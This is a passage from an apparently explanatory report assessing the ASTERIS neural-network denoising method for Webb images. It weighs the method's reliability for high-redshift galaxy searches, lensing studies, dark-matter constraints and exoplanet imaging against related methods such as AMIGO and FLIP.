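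The 4.3% rate comes from *EPOCHS-DR2 I* (Austin, Conselice and colleagues, 2026), which studied galaxies at redshifts between 6.5 and 16.5. This rate is probably too optimistic for the ASTERIS list, because astronomers tend to take spectra of the brightest and most convincing candidates, and many of these galaxies are at lower redshifts. In the same study, about 85% of the best candidates above redshift 10.5 had not been observed with NIRSpec, Webb's near-infrared spectrograph.

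The GOODS-South result is the closest match in location, since the JADES Origins Field lies in that region. But that sample is small (2 impostors out of 19), and its galaxies are much brighter than most on the ASTERIS list. Sun and Yan had too few spectra to measure an error rate for F115W dropouts fainter than about magnitude −18.5, and 121 of the 125 ASTERIS F115W dropouts are fainter than that.

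The CAPERS results also show how individual selection rules affect the error rate. Donnan and colleagues counted a redshift as correct if it was within 15% of the true value of 1 + z. When they treated all redshifts as equally likely, about 35% of the estimates above 8.5 were correct. When they accounted for how rare bright early galaxies are, this rose to 77%, but the share of real early galaxies they recovered fell from 79% to 69%. Guo and colleagues did not account for this rarity in their fits, so adding it would be a simple way to test their list.

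The other rules in the ASTERIS search were stricter than those for the whole CAPERS sample. It required a drop of at least 1.3 magnitudes, and a Balmer break is very unlikely to exceed about 1.5. The JADES Origins Field also has seven medium-width filters, which locate a break more precisely than wide filters alone.

This protection depends on accurate error estimates. When a source is invisible in the dropout filter, the minimum size of its break depends on the faintest source the image could have shown. If the true noise were twice the listed value, that limit would be about 0.75 magnitudes brighter. An apparent minimum break of 1.3 magnitudes would then be only 0.55, which an ordinary Balmer break could easily produce.

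A galaxy with a wrong redshift estimate can still be an early galaxy, but it may belong in a different redshift group. Hainline and colleagues note that estimates from images are often somewhat too high, partly because hydrogen in and around early galaxies softens the edge of the Lyman break. Austin and colleagues describe a candidate at an estimated redshift of 15 whose spectrum gave 13.53. The median redshift of the ASTERIS F115W dropouts is 9.51, so a modest downward shift would move many of them below 9.

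Based on these results, an error rate of 10% to 35% seems reasonable for the brighter ASTERIS candidates. No survey has measured the rate for the fainter candidates, which make up most of the list, and it could be considerably higher. If a third of the whole list were false, about 108 candidates would remain. That is still twice the earlier count, although some of the earlier candidates may be false too.

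Astronomers could also check the list against Hainline and colleagues' catalogue of 2,081 objects above redshift 8, which includes this field and reaches about the same absolute magnitude as ASTERIS. A candidate on both lists would be more convincing, since agreement between catalogues worked well as a check in CAPERS. But a source visible only after cleaning would be missing from the ordinary catalogue whether it was real or not.

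### A lensed arc in Abell S1063

ASTERIS has also contributed to a second search. *A Strongly Lensed Ultra-faint Arc at z ≈ 10* (Yu, Li and colleagues, June 2026) reports a lensed arc behind Abell S1063, a candidate galaxy named GAR10. Five of the paper's seven authors also worked on ASTERIS, including Cai and the *Science* paper's three first authors, so this is a new application by the same team and not an independent test.

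The team cleaned the GLIMPSE images with ASTERIS and found an F115W dropout, an arc partly covered by a bright galaxy in the cluster. Measurements from the original images did not meet the colour rules for a dropout. The team still used the original images to model and subtract the bright galaxy's light, because the modelling works better when the noise is unaltered. It also measured the arc's brightness and redshift in those images.

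The resulting redshift was 9.94, with an uncertainty of about 0.3. This is a sensible way to use ASTERIS, because an error in the cleaned brightness can't affect the final redshift. It also makes ASTERIS's contribution harder to judge. Once the team had removed the foreground galaxy, the original images showed the Lyman break clearly, so a search of those subtracted images might have found the arc without any noise removal.

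GAR10 is also not a good test of the faintest detections, because magnification makes it appear at roughly magnitude 27.6, more than three magnitudes brighter than the faintest galaxies in the JADES Origins Field. The training data also included GLIMPSE, so the earlier concern about training and searching on the same field applies here.

The estimate of GAR10's true brightness depends on the lens model. The preferred model gives a magnification of about 43 and an absolute magnitude of about −15.8. A model with a less massive foreground galaxy gives a magnification of only about 10, which would make GAR10 about 1.6 magnitudes brighter.

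GAR10 also appears unexpectedly bright in the 2.00-micrometre filter. Yu and colleagues suggest that the galaxy may contain very hot stars with almost no elements heavier than helium, perhaps resembling the first generation of stars, or that it may have strong emission lines that fall within the filter. They say a spectrum is needed to distinguish between these explanations.

### Spectra of the new candidates

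None of the new ASTERIS candidates had a spectrum when *Science* published the paper, and none appears to have a published spectrum as of early December 2026. GAR10 has no published spectrum either.

Webb may never obtain reliable redshifts for the faintest candidates. CAPERS observed each target for between 1.6 and 4.7 hours and obtained reliable redshifts for most sources brighter than about magnitude 27.6. Many ASTERIS candidates are at magnitude 31 or fainter. Because signal-to-noise grows with the square root of exposure time, reaching the same quality at magnitude 31 would take about 525 times as long, or roughly 800 to 2,500 hours. A galaxy with strong emission lines would need less time, because its light is concentrated at a few wavelengths.

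Brighter candidates are more realistic targets. At magnitude 29.5, the same calculation gives about 50 to 160 hours, and NIRSpec can observe many galaxies at once. A programme of that length could measure the error rate for a sample of the new candidates and test whether it rises at fainter magnitudes.

Lensing clusters offer a way to test how often a marginal detection in an ASTERIS-cleaned image is a real early galaxy, without the hundreds of hours that the faintest objects in the JADES Origins Field would require. Magnification can make an intrinsically faint galaxy bright enough for a spectrum, as it might for GAR10. Astronomers could run ASTERIS on only eight exposures of such a field, in which some of these galaxies would be close to the detection limit, and then take spectra of the candidates it found.

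## Could ASTERIS help in the study of dark matter and dark energy?

Xinhua's report lists dark matter and dark energy as future subjects for ASTERIS but does not explain how it would help study them. The possible uses below are inferred from how astronomers already study these subjects with images: strong lensing, weak lensing, counts of very faint early galaxies, and searches for faint structures around nearby galaxies. Of these, only the two kinds of lensing can also help in studying dark energy. Exploding stars are another standard way to measure dark energy, but ASTERIS is poorly suited to them because it tends to suppress light that changes between exposures.

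### Strong lensing

The gravity of a galaxy or galaxy cluster bends the light that passes it. If a more distant galaxy lies almost directly behind, its image stretches into an arc or a ring. The ring's angular radius, θ, gives the total mass inside it:

M = (c² / 4G) × (D_L × D_S / D_LS) × θ²

Here c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant, D_L and D_S are the distances to the lens and the source, and D_LS is the distance between them. Astronomers subtract the mass of the stars and gas, and the rest is dark matter. *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1). Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration* (Scott, 2026) describes a new catalogue of lenses from the Euclid space telescope, in which the typical radius is 0.85 arcseconds. An error of 0.02 arcseconds in that radius, half a pixel in the Tsinghua team's images, would change the calculated mass by about 5%.

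Arcs can also reveal small clumps of dark matter, because a clump near an arc shifts or kinks a short piece of it. The standard theory assumes cold dark matter, whose particles moved slowly in the early universe, and predicts many more small clumps than some alternatives do.

The lenses useful for studying dark energy are the rare ones with two sources at different distances. The ratio of the two ring radii depends mostly on those distances, and so on how the universe has expanded. For a lens at redshift 0.22 with sources at 0.61 and 2.3, and a standard mass profile, changing dark energy's ratio of pressure to density from −1 to −0.9 changes the ratio of the radii by only about 0.4%. For a ring of 0.85 arcseconds, that is less than a tenth of a pixel.

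Deeper images could reveal fainter arcs and second rings. Dima, O'Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *High-Redshift Gravitational Lens Discoveries in JWST NIRCam using AnomalyMatch*, searched 614,015 sources in Webb images and found 58 candidate lenses, 37 of them new. They adjusted image contrast to bring out faint arcs close to the bright cores of galaxies. ASTERIS would help least near those cores, because pixels above 3σ bypass its network. It should be more useful for arcs far from bright galaxies, such as some of those around clusters.

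Finding more lenses is not the main difficulty, though. Scott lists 15,072 high-confidence candidates, including 84 that may have two sources, and expects more than 100,000 in Euclid's full wide survey. For many studies, better measurements of known lenses would be more useful than additional faint lenses.

#### What the similarity score measures

The evidence from ASTERIS is one arc in the GLIMPSE images. Guo and colleagues compared it with the 168-exposure image using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which rose from 0.59 with co-addition to 0.81 with ASTERIS. The standard formula for two images x and y is

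SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

where μ is the average brightness, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of the pixel values, σₓᵧ is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The score is high when the two images have similar brightness and contrast, and when their bright and dark pixels fall in the same places.

Noise alone can explain a low score. If one image equals the other plus random noise, and the noise has k times the variance of the arc's light, the score is 2/(2 + k), ignoring the constants. A score of 0.59 then means k is about 1.4, and 0.81 means it is about 0.5. On this simple reading, ASTERIS cut the noise amplitude in the arc by a factor of about 1.7. The arc is easier to see, but its exact shape could still be wrong.

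SSIM also tolerates errors that would matter to an astronomer. If a network dimmed every pixel by 20% and added no noise, the score would still be about 0.95. The team calculated the score only inside 3σ contours, so it covers only the clearer part of the arc. A single score also can't show whether the remaining differences are spread evenly or concentrated in a false kink.

To build a mass model, astronomers predict the arc that a given distribution of mass would produce, then adjust the mass until the prediction fits the pixels. They judge the fit by dividing the difference at each pixel by the expected noise. In a cleaned image, the remaining errors are correlated between pixels and their size is uncertain, so a wrong model could appear to fit well. A network that has learned how arcs usually look could also smooth away a kink caused by dark matter, or turn a noise peak into one. Chen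 and colleagues note that astronomers doing precise work often avoid restored images for this reason and fit models directly to the noisy data.

Yu and colleagues similarly measured the arc in Abell S1063 in the original images. Their preferred mass model puts the foreground galaxy at about 3 × 10¹¹ solar masses, which they think is probably too high. The model also predicts another image of the same source elsewhere in the field, too faint to identify in the current data.

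Searching for that image would be a good use of ASTERIS. The arc appears at about magnitude 27.6 with a magnification of 43, so an image magnified only twice would be near magnitude 31. Finding it would support the preferred model over the one with a lighter foreground galaxy, and astronomers would need only its position and rough colours.

As of early December 2026, this appears to be the only published lensing study that uses ASTERIS. Other researchers are trying related methods, such as removing blur instead of noise (*Improving Lens Modelling from Ground-Based Imaging with Deconvolution*, 2026).

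Astronomers could use the GLIMPSE images to find out whether mass models based on ASTERIS-cleaned images are reliable. They could clean several separate sets of eight exposures with ASTERIS, fit the same type of model to each, and compare the masses with the result from all 168 exposures. They could also add simulated arcs, some distorted by a dark clump and some not, to the individual exposures and check whether the fits find clumps only where they were simulated.

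### Weak lensing

Matter along the way stretches the images of most distant galaxies very slightly, rather than into arcs, an effect called shear. A shear of 0.03 makes a round galaxy look about 6% longer than it is wide. Galaxies also vary in their true shapes, with a typical scatter of about 0.3 in the same units, so one galaxy provides almost no information about the shear. Averaging over N galaxies reduces the scatter to 0.3/√N, and the remaining pattern traces the dark matter.

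To study dark energy, astronomers divide the galaxies by distance and compare the shear in each group. This shows how quickly matter gathered into clumps over time. Dark energy slows that process by making the universe expand faster.

Deeper images could reveal more galaxies. Congedo, Sereno and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid*, measured about 26 galaxies per square arcminute down to magnitude 24.5 in early Euclid data, and about 75 down to magnitude 27. Using all 75 would reduce the scatter of the average by a factor of up to 1.7. But Euclid had already detected these galaxies without ASTERIS, and measuring the shapes of the faint ones is harder than detecting them.

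Removing pixel noise also can't remove the natural variety of galaxy shapes. If pixel noise adds an error of 0.1 to a natural scatter of 0.3, the total scatter is 0.316, and removing all the pixel noise would reduce it by only 5%. The gain would be larger for fainter galaxies, where pixel noise matters more.

#### How accurate the shapes must be

Astronomers describe errors in shear with a simple equation, given for example in *Impact of PSF misestimation and galaxy population bias on precision shear measurement* (2024):

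measured shear = (1 + m) × true shear + c

The multiplicative bias, m, makes every distortion too large or too small. The additive bias, c, creates a distortion where none exists. Astronomers can correct either one if they know it accurately enough, so Euclid's requirements limit the uncertainty in m and c. Congedo and colleagues list the limits, which become stricter as the survey covers more sky:

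| Euclid release | Area (square degrees) | Uncertainty allowed in m | Uncertainty allowed in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick release of 2025 | 63 | 0.03 | 0.0045 |
| First main release | 1,700 | 0.0057 | 0.00086 |
| Final survey | 14,000 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

For the final survey, the uncertainty in the multiplicative bias m may shift a shear of 0.03 by no more than 0.00006. *Euclid. I. Overview of the Euclid mission* (2024) gives a limit of 0.00015 for the additive bias c.

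The Tsinghua team's PSF check can't show that ASTERIS meets these limits, because the team averaged each PSF around its centre. If the network stretched every star slightly in one direction, the profile would widen along one axis and narrow along the other, so the average would hardly change. A stretch shared by many galaxies would look like an effect of dark matter. According to *Euclid preparation. LIII. LensMC, weak lensing cosmic shear measurement with forward modelling* (2024), Euclid can tolerate an uncertainty of only about 0.001 in the fraction of the PSF's elongation that carries over into the measured galaxy shapes.

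Astronomers normally measure the PSF from stars and apply it to galaxies, but ASTERIS could make the PSF width differ between the two, because the bright pixels of a star bypass the network while a faint galaxy goes through it. A study of the cluster Abell 2390, *Euclid* (2025), found that a small difference in width shifts m by about 0.01, roughly five times the limit for the final survey.

The network could also make real galaxies slightly rounder if it had learned that faint objects are usually compact and round. A 1% reduction in their average elongation would give m = −0.01. The PSF check would not detect this change because every artificial source in it was a point.

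Even a good test of galaxy shapes would need far more sources than the ASTERIS test used. With a shear of 0.03, the uncertainty in m from N galaxies is about 0.3/(0.03√N). For 50,000 galaxies, the number of artificial sources in the ASTERIS test, it is 0.045, more than 20 times the limit. The LensMC paper calculates that about 400 million galaxies are needed, for an uncertainty of 0.0005. *Euclid preparation. Refining input galaxy shape distributions for shear calibration simulations* (2026) also uses 0.0005 as its error budget, but reduces the work by simulating matched galaxies whose natural shapes and pixel noise cancel, and by using shears of up to 0.2.

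Astronomers might try to avoid these problems by finding galaxies in the cleaned images and measuring their shapes in the originals. This would still leave detection bias, which the same study distinguishes from measurement bias. If galaxies are easier to find when shear has made them rounder, the sample's average shape is wrong even if every individual measurement is right.

#### Where the limits are looser

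The masses and numbers of galaxy clusters also help astronomers measure how matter has gathered over time. Clusters produce a stronger signal, and Congedo and colleagues say that cluster studies can tolerate larger errors, of about 1% or more. But no one has shown that ASTERIS preserves galaxy shapes even to 1%.

Its output also fits awkwardly with Euclid's main analysis, which models the PSF separately in every exposure, while ASTERIS combines the exposures into one image. Vaheb and colleagues, writing about stacks in general, say that the blur and noise of a single exposure can be easier to model.

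An indirect use of ASTERIS seems more realistic. Galaxies too faint to detect still overlap with brighter ones and distort their measured shapes. *Controlling weak-lensing shear biases from undetected galaxies* (2025) investigates how accurately simulations must include these faint galaxies. Astronomers could use ASTERIS to help estimate their numbers and sizes in a few deep fields, then put those estimates into the simulations. They would need to correct for false and missing sources, but would not have to measure the shear of any galaxy in a cleaned image.

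Other machine-learning work on weak lensing can look similar to ASTERIS but has a different purpose. *Denoising weak lensing mass maps with diffusion model and generative adversarial network* (2025) describes methods for removing noise from maps of dark matter, which astronomers make after measuring the galaxies. Most of that noise comes from natural variation in galaxy shapes. A review, *Machine-learning applications for weak-lensing cosmology* (2026), describes tests on Subaru data in which one such method recovered small galaxy clusters hidden by this noise.

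Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *D4CNN×AnaCal* that machine-learning models trained without regard to shear can introduce significant biases. Their network treats rotated and mirrored galaxies identically by design, and they correct its output by calculating how it responds to a small shear. So far they have demonstrated this method on isolated simulated galaxies with a known PSF. The ASTERIS team rotated and flipped its training images, which encourages the model to treat all directions equally but does not guarantee it.

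The decisive test would add simulated galaxies with a known shear to individual exposures before ASTERIS combines them. Astronomers would then measure the shear biases m and c for galaxies of different sizes and brightnesses. They could later compare results from real images with Euclid's own. According to *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026), the images and catalogues came out in November 2026, and the shear measurements are due in June 2027.

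### Counting the faintest galaxies

Galaxies form inside clumps of dark matter called halos, so the number of small galaxies depends on the type of dark matter. Warm dark matter would consist of lighter, faster particles that escaped from small clumps before those clumps could grow. Fuzzy dark matter would consist of particles so light that they behave like waves on the scale of a galaxy, which also prevents small halos from forming. Both types should result in fewer faint galaxies, with a larger shortage for lighter particles.

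Muñoz, Chisholm and colleagues (2026) used this effect in *A GLIMPSE of Dark Matter* to show, with 95% confidence, that warm dark matter particles must be heavier than 3.2 kiloelectronvolts (keV). For comparison, an electron has a mass of 511 keV. They combined Hubble and Subaru data with GLIMPSE counts at redshifts of about 4 to 8, which reach an absolute magnitude of about −12 with gravitational lensing. Tests based on the nearer universe set stronger limits of about 6 keV individually and 10 keV combined, but they rely on different assumptions.

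The main difficulty is that feedback from radiation and exploding stars can look like warm dark matter, because both make faint galaxies scarce. Muñoz and colleagues therefore let star formation efficiency vary in their model and included a halo mass below which star formation shuts down. The counts kept rising towards fainter galaxies, so the team found no need for warm dark matter.

*Dark Matter Constraints from Small-Scale Cosmic Structure* (2026) reports a lower limit of 5.6 × 10⁻²² electronvolts on the mass of fuzzy dark matter particles, based on Webb galaxy counts. The review also describes a cautionary example from 2018, when researchers interpreted an apparent shortage of faint galaxies in Hubble images as a sign of fuzzy dark matter. They predicted that Webb would find almost no galaxies above redshift 10, but it has found many.

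The ASTERIS candidates in the JADES Origins Field are not faint enough to compete with these measurements. The faintest have an absolute magnitude of about −16, while a galaxy at −12 emits about 40 times less light. The candidates are also at redshifts of about 9 and above, which Muñoz and colleagues left out because star formation at those times is less well understood. Warm dark matter would have a stronger effect at those redshifts, so counts of these galaxies could become valuable once the models improve. In *Fuzzy Dark Matter Halo Mass Functions at Cosmic Dawn*, Ghara, Lidz and colleagues (2026) expect galaxies as faint as −13 at redshift 10 or higher, seen behind lensing clusters, to provide a powerful test of fuzzy dark matter.

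Running ASTERIS on cluster fields is therefore the better plan, although the benefit could be modest. When Muñoz and colleagues removed all galaxies fainter than magnitude −14, their measurement of the strength of matter clumping hardly changed. Uncertainty about star formation, the lens model and variation between fields may matter more than a few extra faint galaxies.

False and missing galaxies push the result in opposite directions:

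true number = candidates × purity / completeness

Suppose a search finds 20 candidates in its faintest group with a completeness of 10%. If all 20 are real, there are about 200 galaxies. If half are false, there are only about 100. A warm dark matter model that predicts 100 would then be correct, but an astronomer who assumed every candidate was real would rule it out. The opposite mistake occurs if the astronomer assumes a completeness of 10% when it is really 5%. The estimate would be half the true number of galaxies, and the apparent shortage could look like evidence for warm dark matter.

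The ASTERIS counts can't yet support a limit on dark matter because their purity and completeness are so uncertain at the faint end. Astronomers would first need the same artificial-galaxy tests and spectra as for the early-galaxy search. They could then repeat the dark matter calculation with these uncertainties included. Redshifts of 4 to 8 would be best to start with, because models of star formation are more reliable there.

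### Dwarf galaxies and the outskirts of nearby galaxies

Cold dark matter theory also predicts that large galaxies today are surrounded by many small halos, and that some of these halos should contain dwarf galaxies. Astronomers count these dwarfs and trace streams of stars that larger galaxies have pulled out of them. A stream's path depends on the gravity of the surrounding halo, and a small clump of dark matter can leave a gap in the stream.

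Deeper images would help to find both. ASTERIS has a clear advantage for dwarf galaxies near enough to separate into individual stars, because stars are point sources, which the team tested it on most thoroughly. Seeing stars one magnitude fainter would make a sparse dwarf stand out better. But distant compact galaxies also become more numerous at fainter magnitudes, and astronomers would have to separate them from stars by shape and colour.

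The evidence for faint, diffuse light comes mainly from one spiral galaxy in the GLIMPSE images. Guo and colleagues compared its outer arms at 0.9 micrometres with the 168-exposure image, and the SSIM score rose from 0.37 to 0.67. Under the same assumptions as for the arc, this means the noise fell by a factor of about 1.9. The team also compared the brightness along a line through the galaxy with the deep image. These checks suggest that ASTERIS can recover real faint structure, but they don't show how much of the total light it preserves.

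The galaxy is also small on the sky, whereas the outskirts of a nearby galaxy can extend over many arcminutes. Each training image was only about 5 arcseconds wide, and the software subtracted the median brightness from every training pair. A smooth glow much wider than the image would have looked like background, so the network had little chance to learn to preserve it. ASTERIS therefore needs a separate test on streams and halos of this size.

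To test ASTERIS, astronomers could add artificial dwarf galaxies and stellar streams to real exposures, varying their brightness and making them 1 to 60 arcseconds wide. They could then measure how many ASTERIS recovers and how much of their light remains. A successful search would provide only a list of objects and their starlight. To measure the dark matter in a dwarf galaxy, astronomers also need the speeds of its stars, which they get from spectra.

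## Could ASTERIS help in the study of exoplanets?

The ASTERIS paper contains no test on exoplanets, and most methods of finding planets don't use the deep, stacked images that the model needs. Transits mostly reveal planets within 1 au of their star (the Earth's distance from the Sun), while radial velocity and microlensing extend the search to about 10 au (Strampelli, Carter et al., *The JWST Sub-Jupiters Survey*, 2026). For planets farther out, astronomers rely mainly on direct imaging, which is the closest fit for ASTERIS.

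### Transits, microlensing and radial velocity

A transit occurs when a planet passes in front of its star and blocks some of the light. Jupiter is about one-tenth as wide as the Sun, so it would block about (1/10)², or 1%, of the Sun's light. Astronomers measure a star's brightness repeatedly to look for this dip.

ASTERIS could erase that dip. The star's central pixels are far above the 3σ cut, so they bypass the network, and the software takes their median across the exposures. Suppose a pixel normally reads 10,000 units and falls to 9,900 during the transit. Without noise, a stack of eight exposures would give these values:

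| Exposures during the transit | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 9,975 | 10,000 |
| 4 of 8 | 9,950 | 9,950 |
| 6 of 8 | 9,925 | 9,900 |

If two of the eight exposures are taken during the transit, the median shows no dip. If six are, the median is dimmed by the full transit depth, but the result is a single image with no earlier brightness to compare it with. Astronomers could stack the exposures from before and during the transit separately, which would preserve the 1% difference. However, the network would have contributed nothing to that result, and a median of eight readings is about 16% noisier than their mean.

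Choosing a fainter star to get its light through the network doesn't help. To measure a 1% dip at 5σ, astronomers need a total signal-to-noise ratio of 500 on the star. Spread over 100 exposures, that is still 50 in each, which puts the star's centre well above the cut. Researchers also have neural networks made for transit data, such as those in *Efficient reduction of stellar contamination and noise in planetary transmission spectra* (2026).

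In microlensing, the gravity of a star briefly magnifies a more distant star behind it, and a planet orbiting the nearer star can add a bump in brightness that lasts hours or days. ASTERIS would tend to suppress the bump if it appeared in only one or two exposures. ASTERIS might help astronomers make the reference image of the unchanging field, which they subtract from each new exposure. But if it dimmed a faint star in the reference image, that star would seem too bright after every subtraction.

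The radial-velocity method measures how a planet's gravity pulls its star back and forth, which shifts the lines in the star's spectrum. Jupiter moves the Sun at about 12 metres per second, changing the wavelengths by only 4 parts in 100 million. ASTERIS would need a new network for spectra, and a tiny change in the shape of a line could be mistaken for a planet's signal.

### Why starlight is the main obstacle in direct imaging

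Even the brightest young giant planets are about 100,000 times (12.5 magnitudes) fainter than their stars in the near-infrared, according to *Imaging exoplanets below the telescope stability limit* (Ferrer-Chavez, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A coronagraph, a mask inside the camera, blocks most of the starlight, but imperfections in the optics scatter some of the rest into bright spots called speckles. These can resemble planets in both shape and brightness (Cantero, Sabalbal and colleagues, *New substellar candidates identified through deep learning in the F150 sample*, 2026).

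Many speckles stay in nearly the same place from one exposure to the next, so ASTERIS would keep them. If a planet and a speckle are both at 2σ in each of eight exposures, averaging raises both to 5.7σ, and the network has no basis for removing either, because both appear in every exposure. A speckle at 10σ would bypass the network and pass through the median at full brightness.

Astronomers therefore build a model of the starlight and subtract it. *DMAJOR* (2026), a Webb survey of planet-forming disks, describes two common ways to do this. Reference differential imaging uses images of another star. Angular differential imaging uses images of the same star with the telescope turned to different angles, so the planet appears to move around the star while the speckles stay fixed in the camera.

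Turning the telescope would help ASTERIS a little, because the speckles would move once astronomers aligned the exposures on the sky. Suppose Webb takes four exposures, turns by 10 degrees, and takes four more. A speckle 0.5 arcseconds from the star would move by only 0.09 arcseconds, less than the 0.14-arcsecond width of a star's image at 4.4 micrometres. A speckle 2 arcseconds from the star would move by 0.35 arcseconds, but it would still appear in four exposures at each position. The network could treat that repetition as a real source, as it did when the Tsinghua team gave it duplicated exposures.

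### Planets far from their stars

Farther from the star, speckles fade and background noise becomes the main limit on detection. Strampelli and colleagues measured where this happens in three Webb programmes that searched for planets lighter than Jupiter around young, nearby stars. The programme with the brightest stars could detect planets with about 2 millionths of their star's light, compared with 10 millionths in a programme with fainter stars. Yet the faintest planets detectable in both programmes had almost the same brightness, about magnitude 21.3 to 21.4 at 4.4 micrometres. If leftover starlight had set this limit, it would have been worse around the brighter stars. The researchers conclude that background noise set the limit beyond about 2 to 4 arcseconds from the star.

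The best case for ASTERIS is a cold planet far from its star, which appears as a faint point on a nearly empty background, much like the artificial sources in the Tsinghua team's main test. The largest group of stars in the survey has a median distance of 37 parsecs (about 120 light-years), where 2 arcseconds corresponds to 74 au, more than twice Neptune's distance from the Sun.

The survey also imaged 11 faint stars without the coronagraph. These images reached about magnitude 22.2 and used four pointings per star, which matches the four-exposure version of ASTERIS. They also include the 4.4-micrometre filter, which was part of the Webb training data, so they look like the easiest place to start. Coronagraph images would be harder because the star has to stay behind the mask. The telescope can hardly move between exposures, so a detector flaw may fall on the same spot every time.

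It is hard to predict how many more planets a gain of one magnitude would reveal. For one young group of stars, the lightest planet the survey could detect ranges from about 0.09 to 0.41 Jupiter masses, depending on which model of the planet's atmosphere is used.

Deeper images would also contain more background stars and galaxies. Around the first 150 stars of SHINE, a survey with the Very Large Telescope in Chile, astronomers found 1,483 candidate sources and confirmed 1,176 of them as background objects. Cantero and colleagues reanalysed the same stars with a neural network and found 13 new candidates, but only one remains a strong target.

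Strampelli and colleagues screen candidates by colour, because planets are fainter at 2.0 micrometres than at 4.4, while background stars are brighter at 2.0. ASTERIS could make a background object look like a planet by removing its weak light at 2.0 micrometres. The same kind of error could affect the search for early galaxies.

*Probing the Outskirts of M Dwarf Planetary Systems* (2025) reports two marginal candidates from a Webb survey of nine young, low-mass stars. The survey could detect planets of about 0.2 Jupiter masses at 10 au. Images cleaned with ASTERIS might help astronomers decide which candidates to observe again, but a second observation would be much stronger evidence, because a real planet moves across the sky with its star.

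### AMIGO and other methods built for planets

Like ASTERIS, AMIGO uses a neural network to improve Webb images without new hardware, but it was designed for planets close to their stars. It corrects data from the Aperture Masking Interferometer (AMI), a seven-hole mask in one of Webb's cameras. Light from each pair of holes forms a pattern of stripes, which astronomers can use to search closer to a star than a coronagraph allows.

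After launch, AMI performed worse than expected on bright stars. The main cause was the brighter-fatter effect, in which electric charge spills from bright pixels into their neighbours and makes bright stars look wider than faint ones. Astronomers normally correct AMI data by comparing the target with another star, but the spill can differ between the two stars. The University of Sydney's *How Sydney students are sharpening the view* (2025) withdrew its original comparison of the problem to Hubble's early focus fault as misleading, because the effect is subtle and matters only at the very highest resolution.

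*AMIGO* (Desdoigts, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the whole instrument, from the light entering it to the raw detector readings. A neural network inside the model calculates how charge spreads between pixels. The model was trained on images of single stars and on evenly lit calibration images, then fitted to the target. The network represents only the detector, so it doesn't learn how common planets are or what they look like. ASTERIS learns from images of the sky, which gives it more scope to change a real source.

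The team used AMIGO to detect HD 206893 c, a companion about 1/5,000 as bright as its star and only 0.1 arcseconds from it. Nguyen, Desdoigts and colleagues then used AMIGO on archived Webb data from 2023 and found a possible fifth planet about 7 au from the star HR 8799 (*A Candidate Innermost Fifth Planet In the HR 8799 System*, 2026).

That candidate is only slightly above 3σ, and the results for known planets in the same data give reason for caution. With AMIGO, planet b appeared 3.8 times as bright as expected from earlier measurements, and the measured positions of planets d and e agreed with predictions only within 3σ. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that detector calibration errors contributed to these discrepancies, and that using a single telescope pointing made the errors harder to separate from real light.

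Ferrer-Chavez and colleagues remove starlight from coronagraph images with a method called FLIP, which Caltech's *Erasing the Stars to Find Exoplanets* (2026) describes as a "digital twin" of Webb. FLIP adjusts a physical model of the telescope to match a reference star, then readjusts it to match the target, allowing for small changes in the optics and pointing between the two observations. The fit has about a million adjustable values and takes around 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

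The gains were largest near the star. In one case, with reference images taken four months earlier, FLIP detected sources about 15 times fainter (2.9 magnitudes) than the standard method could at 0.5 arcseconds from the star, and about 5 times fainter (1.7 magnitudes) at 1 arcsecond. FLIP also produced the first detection of the planet 51 Eridani b at 4.3 micrometres. These results are much stronger evidence that it can find planets near stars than anything published for ASTERIS. However, FLIP distorted the image of a bright star near one target.

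A noise-removal network could be combined with starlight removal, as in ExoMILD, a method for SPHERE, the Very Large Telescope's planet-finding camera. Bodrito, Flasseur and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Deep learning for exoplanet detection and characterization by direct imaging*. It first uses a statistical model of the speckles to calculate how strongly each position resembles a planet. A U-Net, the same general type of network as in ASTERIS, then cleans the resulting map. With images in two colours, the full method had a detection score of 0.762 out of 1, compared with 0.515 for a standard method.

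### Objects that move

Combining data too early can also destroy the signal from an asteroid. Webb reads its detector several times during an exposure, and the standard software fits a straight line to the charge in each pixel. This works for a star, whose light arrives steadily, but an asteroid may cross a pixel during only part of the exposure. Its light then spreads along a faint trail.

In *Increasing Sensitivity to Trailed Solar System Objects in Archival JWST NIRCam Imaging*, Girmenia and Metchev (2026) subtract each reading from the next, so four readings give three short images. They then shift these images to follow an asteroid and combine its light. They tested the method on 13 moving objects and on artificial ones added to real images, and found a sensitivity gain of about 1.1 to 1.4 magnitudes for typical exposures.

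This is similar to the gain from ASTERIS, but it depends on tracking when the light arrived. ASTERIS aligns exposures on fixed stars and galaxies, so it would tend to remove an asteroid. Astronomers could align the exposures on the asteroid instead if they knew its path. To discover a new asteroid, they would have to try many possible paths.

Planets move much more slowly, but alignment still matters when observations are months or years apart. HR 8799 moves about 0.12 arcseconds a year relative to distant objects, or three pixels in the Tsinghua team's images, and its planets also move as they orbit it. Bodrito and colleagues allowed for this orbital motion when they combined 23 observations of HR 8799 from 2014 to 2022. Aligning those exposures on background galaxies and giving them to ASTERIS would have smeared or suppressed the planets.

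### What an exoplanet version would need

An exoplanet version of ASTERIS should start with separate exposures and remove the starlight from each. Astronomers would then align the resulting images on the host star and use the network mainly in the outer region, where background noise dominates. The software would have to calculate the noise level, σ, separately at different distances from the star, because noise is much stronger near the centre. With a single value, many inner speckles would exceed the 3σ cut and bypass the network.

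ASTERIS's training would need to change too, because the network would learn to preserve any error that the starlight model left in every exposure. Bodrito and colleagues avoid this by adding artificial planets to real data and training the network to recover them. ASTERIS could do the same, although it would no longer train on noisy images alone.

To test the new version, astronomers should add artificial planets to the individual exposures before removing any starlight, at many distances, angles and brightnesses. When the telescope turns, these planets should move in the images as real ones would. To measure the detection limit, astronomers could follow Cantero and colleagues, who adjusted the brightness of 20 artificial planets at each distance from the star until their software recovered 95% of them. They could run this test with and without ASTERIS, and record how much the brightness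 and position of each planet changed.

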